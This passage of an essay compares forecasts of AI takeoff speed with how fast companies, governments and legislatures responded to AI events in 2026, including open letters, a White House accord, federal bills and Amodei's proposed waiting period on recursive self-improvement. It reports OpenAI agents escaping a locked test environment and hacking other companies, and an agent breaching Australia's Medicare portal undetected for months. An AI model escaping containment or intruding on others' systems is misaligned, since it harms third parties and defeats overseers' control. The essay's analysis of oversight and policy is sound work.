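Bostrom's scheme measures time from when a machine matches a person, so it leaves out the years of warning beforehand. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik wondered whether public awareness would build gradually or surge after an "AI Sputnik moment." He also worried that AI might be like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries in an arms race cannot stop.

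### Correcting machines, and using machines to respond

Kelly expected decades of steady progress, during which engineers would reprogram any AI that made unacceptable decisions. In his post on The Technium, he predicted that the world would be watching closely and that most of the friction would come from people disagreeing about what AI should do.

Events in 2026 support part of this. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models. Kelly had expected companies to stop and deal with faults in much this way.

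But engineers can correct only the faults they know about, and the people affected may learn of them late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026), the Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A three-month delay is long even in a slow takeoff, and would take up most of a short one.

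Tomasik thought slightly weaker AIs could help people keep up with stronger ones, and noted that people were already too slow to follow algorithmic stock trading. The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 is the best-known example of both points. US share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to each other. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, stepping in faster than any person could have diagnosed the problem and acted. The price then stopped falling and began to recover.

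Bostrom drew a different lesson from the same event. The safeguard worked because its designers had foreseen that prices might move too fast for people to react, but it covered only what they had foreseen. No similar pause applied to individual shares, so some went on to trade for as little as a penny. US regulators approved a pause for individual shares five weeks later. So the flash crash shows that simple machines can contain faster or more complicated ones when people know which event to look for. An AI trying to avoid detection is a harder case, because the warning sign may never appear.

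Naam now makes a broader version of Tomasik's argument. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) says that wide access to AI gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems, and that people could use one company's AI to check another's. He says he would change his mind if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. His argument is strongest where defenders can act as soon as they find a weakness. A company can patch its website in an afternoon, but a hospital may need months to replace old equipment, even if its AI is good at finding flaws.

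### How quickly people responded in 2026

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that it had 1,324 by August 2, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

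In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the signers' choice not to ask for an immediate slowdown. He argued that companies and governments have to lay the groundwork for cooperation early, or they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. This argument applies Bostrom's point about preparation to the ability to slow down.

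On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to agree on standards in the meantime. He acknowledged that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support.

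On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as audits by internal and external assessors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that in early December a White House task force gave the companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. As of December 5, it was too early to know whether the companies would meet these deadlines.

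Congress has moved more slowly. By mid-September its committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Senator Chris Van Hollen compared them to a glacier, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*.

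Since then the prospects for a law have improved. Democrats won both houses in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January. More than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their jurisdictions. Trump, who would have to sign any law unless Congress overrode a veto, has resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

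By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

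States have acted sooner than Congress. *United States*, a guide by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, lists when their new rules take effect. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

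### Eighteen months at the present pace

These delays can be compared with AI progress using METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can finish. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, task length would double five times in 18 months, growing 32-fold. If models can finish a task of one working week when the SAFE AI Act becomes law, they could finish one of 32 working weeks, more than seven months, when most of the act takes effect.

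The same arithmetic works for the other delays:

| Response | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure to the employees' letter | 7 days | 1.05 times |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the White House accord | 70 days | 1.6 times |
| Medicare breach to the Australian government learning of it | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Accord to the deadline for hiring auditors | 93 days | 1.8 times |
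| Accord to the deadline for minimum standards | 124 days | 2.2 times |
| New York's law, from signature to effect | About 12 months | 10 times |
| SAFE AI Act, from enactment to most measures | 18 months | 32 times |

The last figure leaves out the time Congress needs to pass the bill. If that takes six more months, the total is two years, and task length grows about 100-fold, enough to go from one-week tasks to two-year tasks.

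The trend behind these numbers might not last. At METR's slower estimates of 4.3 and 6.5 months per doubling, 18 months would bring 18-fold and about 7-fold growth. The tasks are also limited to ones that evaluators can score, and Naam's comparison with laboratory work suggests that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice. But even with 7-fold growth, the models in use when a law takes effect would be quite unlike those in use when legislators wrote it. Legislators can allow for this by giving the regulator power to change its standards, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date.

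The record broadly fits what Bostrom expected of a takeoff lasting months or years. Within weeks or months, people used existing tools, including open letters, a company's power over its own training runs and a president's ability to summon executives. They needed much longer to create a new institution. Critics contested the accord from the start because it is voluntary and they don't trust companies to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

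### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent tests and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further.

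The speed limit bears most directly on takeoff. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", or full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without people intervening or understanding the work. He doesn't want to forbid companies from using AI for routine parts of AI research, as they have for years. To prevent full RSI, he suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, after a company trains a model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time the company could not use the model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

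Anthropic has adopted a much shorter delay as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei called this postponement very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

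A mandatory waiting period would limit runaway growth, because such growth depends on ever shorter generations and the wait sets a minimum length. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through at most about four generations a year. The earlier system with falling recalcitrance, which took about a year to climb from 1 to 1,000, would take two years if it could upgrade itself only every three months.

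One weakness of a waiting period is that it limits how often a system can improve its successor, but not by how much. In the example, the system goes from 111 to about 3,200 in the final three-month step. Evaluators who use the wait to study a new model would have to judge how much better the next one might be, and the proposal relies on the agency to extend the wait if the answer is alarming.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise wholly inadequate. He supposed that after self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a level where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and he considered even this generous because there may be fewer than six generations left. On the same assumptions, the longer wait that Amodei wants from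 Congress would add 360 to 540 days, about the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Both totals are too high because people and older models keep doing research during the wait. Suppose a company's research goes twice as fast with its previous model as with no AI, and 2.2 times as fast with its new one. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would take about 82 days with the new model, so it loses only about 8 days. If the new model would instead make research 10 times as fast as with no AI, the same work would take 18 days, so the company loses 72. A waiting period therefore delays research only a little when models improve gradually and much more when one model is far better than the last, which is when people most need the time.

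Häggström also objected that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He argued that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. But if the leader waits alone, it delays the frontier only until the next company catches up. If the runner-up is two months behind, a 90-day wait gains at most two months. Häggström could reply that two months is better than nothing, and that a company willing to stop might persuade others to do the same.

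Other critics think slowing down is the wrong goal. Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs but smaller companies cannot, and that it would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

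Sacks's objection is reasonable for audits and risk assessments, which cost a smaller company nearly as much as a large one. It is weak against the waiting period, because a company without a frontier model would have nothing to wait for, and the leaders would lose the most time. The law would still need to define "significantly greater capabilities", which is difficult when a model can be far ahead in mathematics and behind in judgment.

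Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts they will constrain companies much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and keeps another for its real policy. He also thinks companies have withheld some of the access they promised embedded evaluators, to protect their trade secrets. A waiting period would face the same problem, because an inspector would need to know what thousands of copies of a model are working on inside the company.

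### What people have to prepare beforehand

In their 2025 paper for Forethought, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse assumed that society would respond too slowly. They argued that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

To show what this might be like, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

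MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while people, elections and court cases would not. If everything sped up equally, history would be the same but quicker. In the other version of their thought experiment, the century lasts as long as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Decision-makers would understand less of what was happening and make more serious mistakes. At ten times the pace, the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would span 15 years of ordinary technological change.

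MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if a superintelligent adviser will soon exist, people could leave some hard problems to it, but they think other problems will arrive before a trustworthy adviser does. Some solutions also work only if people act in advance. An agreement to share power after highly capable AI arrives is much easier to reach before anyone has gained that power, and slow institutions need years to reform.

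They recommend starting on six kinds of preparation now. Governments could spread data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single group controls them. Voters, investors and others could try to ensure that the people in charge of the most powerful AI are responsible and accountable. Developers could build AI tools that help with forecasting, negotiation and decisions, so that people already trust them when events speed up. Officials could remove rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI. Lawyers and philosophers could begin work on new areas of law, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space. Researchers could study the intelligence explosion and explain it, so that leaders need less time to catch up.

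Two of these preparations conflict. A government that adopts AI quickly can respond faster, but it also becomes more dependent on systems that a few companies control and that officials may not fully understand. The case for preparing does not depend on a century of progress happening in a decade. If progress only doubles in speed, an institution that takes five years to set up will open after what would previously have been ten years of change. Most of the six preparations would be useful even without an intelligence explosion.

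### Whether slow institutions protect people

The same slowness could delay AI's effects as well as people's responses. Grace notes in *Superintelligence 6* that Kelly had argued faster thinking would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon limit it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI transforms society.

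Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where people who doubt that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases often point to slow clinical trials and stop there. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials can be made faster, for example by doing more of the testing on computers, and how regulators would have to change. They criticize both those who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but not that preserving the status quo is a good aim in itself.

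MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow, so the disagreement is about what follows. When an AI's effects depend on people adopting it, slow adoption gives everyone time. A hospital decides when to let AI diagnose patients, and it can stop. But Hugging Face did not choose to adopt the agents that broke into it, and the Australian government did not choose to have one in its Medicare portal. Slow institutions do not delay cyberattacks, and they may not delay AI research for long either, because AI companies are the most eager users of their own products and need no regulator's approval to let a model write their code.

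Kapoor and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because they doubt whether AI can do the research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, it will slow both takeoff and its effects. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, which would make the tests one of the more useful early warnings.

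For dangers that arrive before society can adapt, they propose resilience, the ability of society to absorb harm and recover, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. Because they expect highly capable models to be widely available, they don't want to rely only on making each model safe. Altman made a similar point in July, when he said on a podcast that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

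Hardening systems also takes time. The US standards agency began its search for encryption that could withstand quantum computers in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind those standards, as VandeHei and Allen reported. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it does not yet threaten anyone's data. Cryptographers formed an emergency review group within days, and Hashim and colleagues wrote that the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade the standards. If the attack becomes practical, every bank, browser maker and government office that has adopted the new standards will have to change its systems again.
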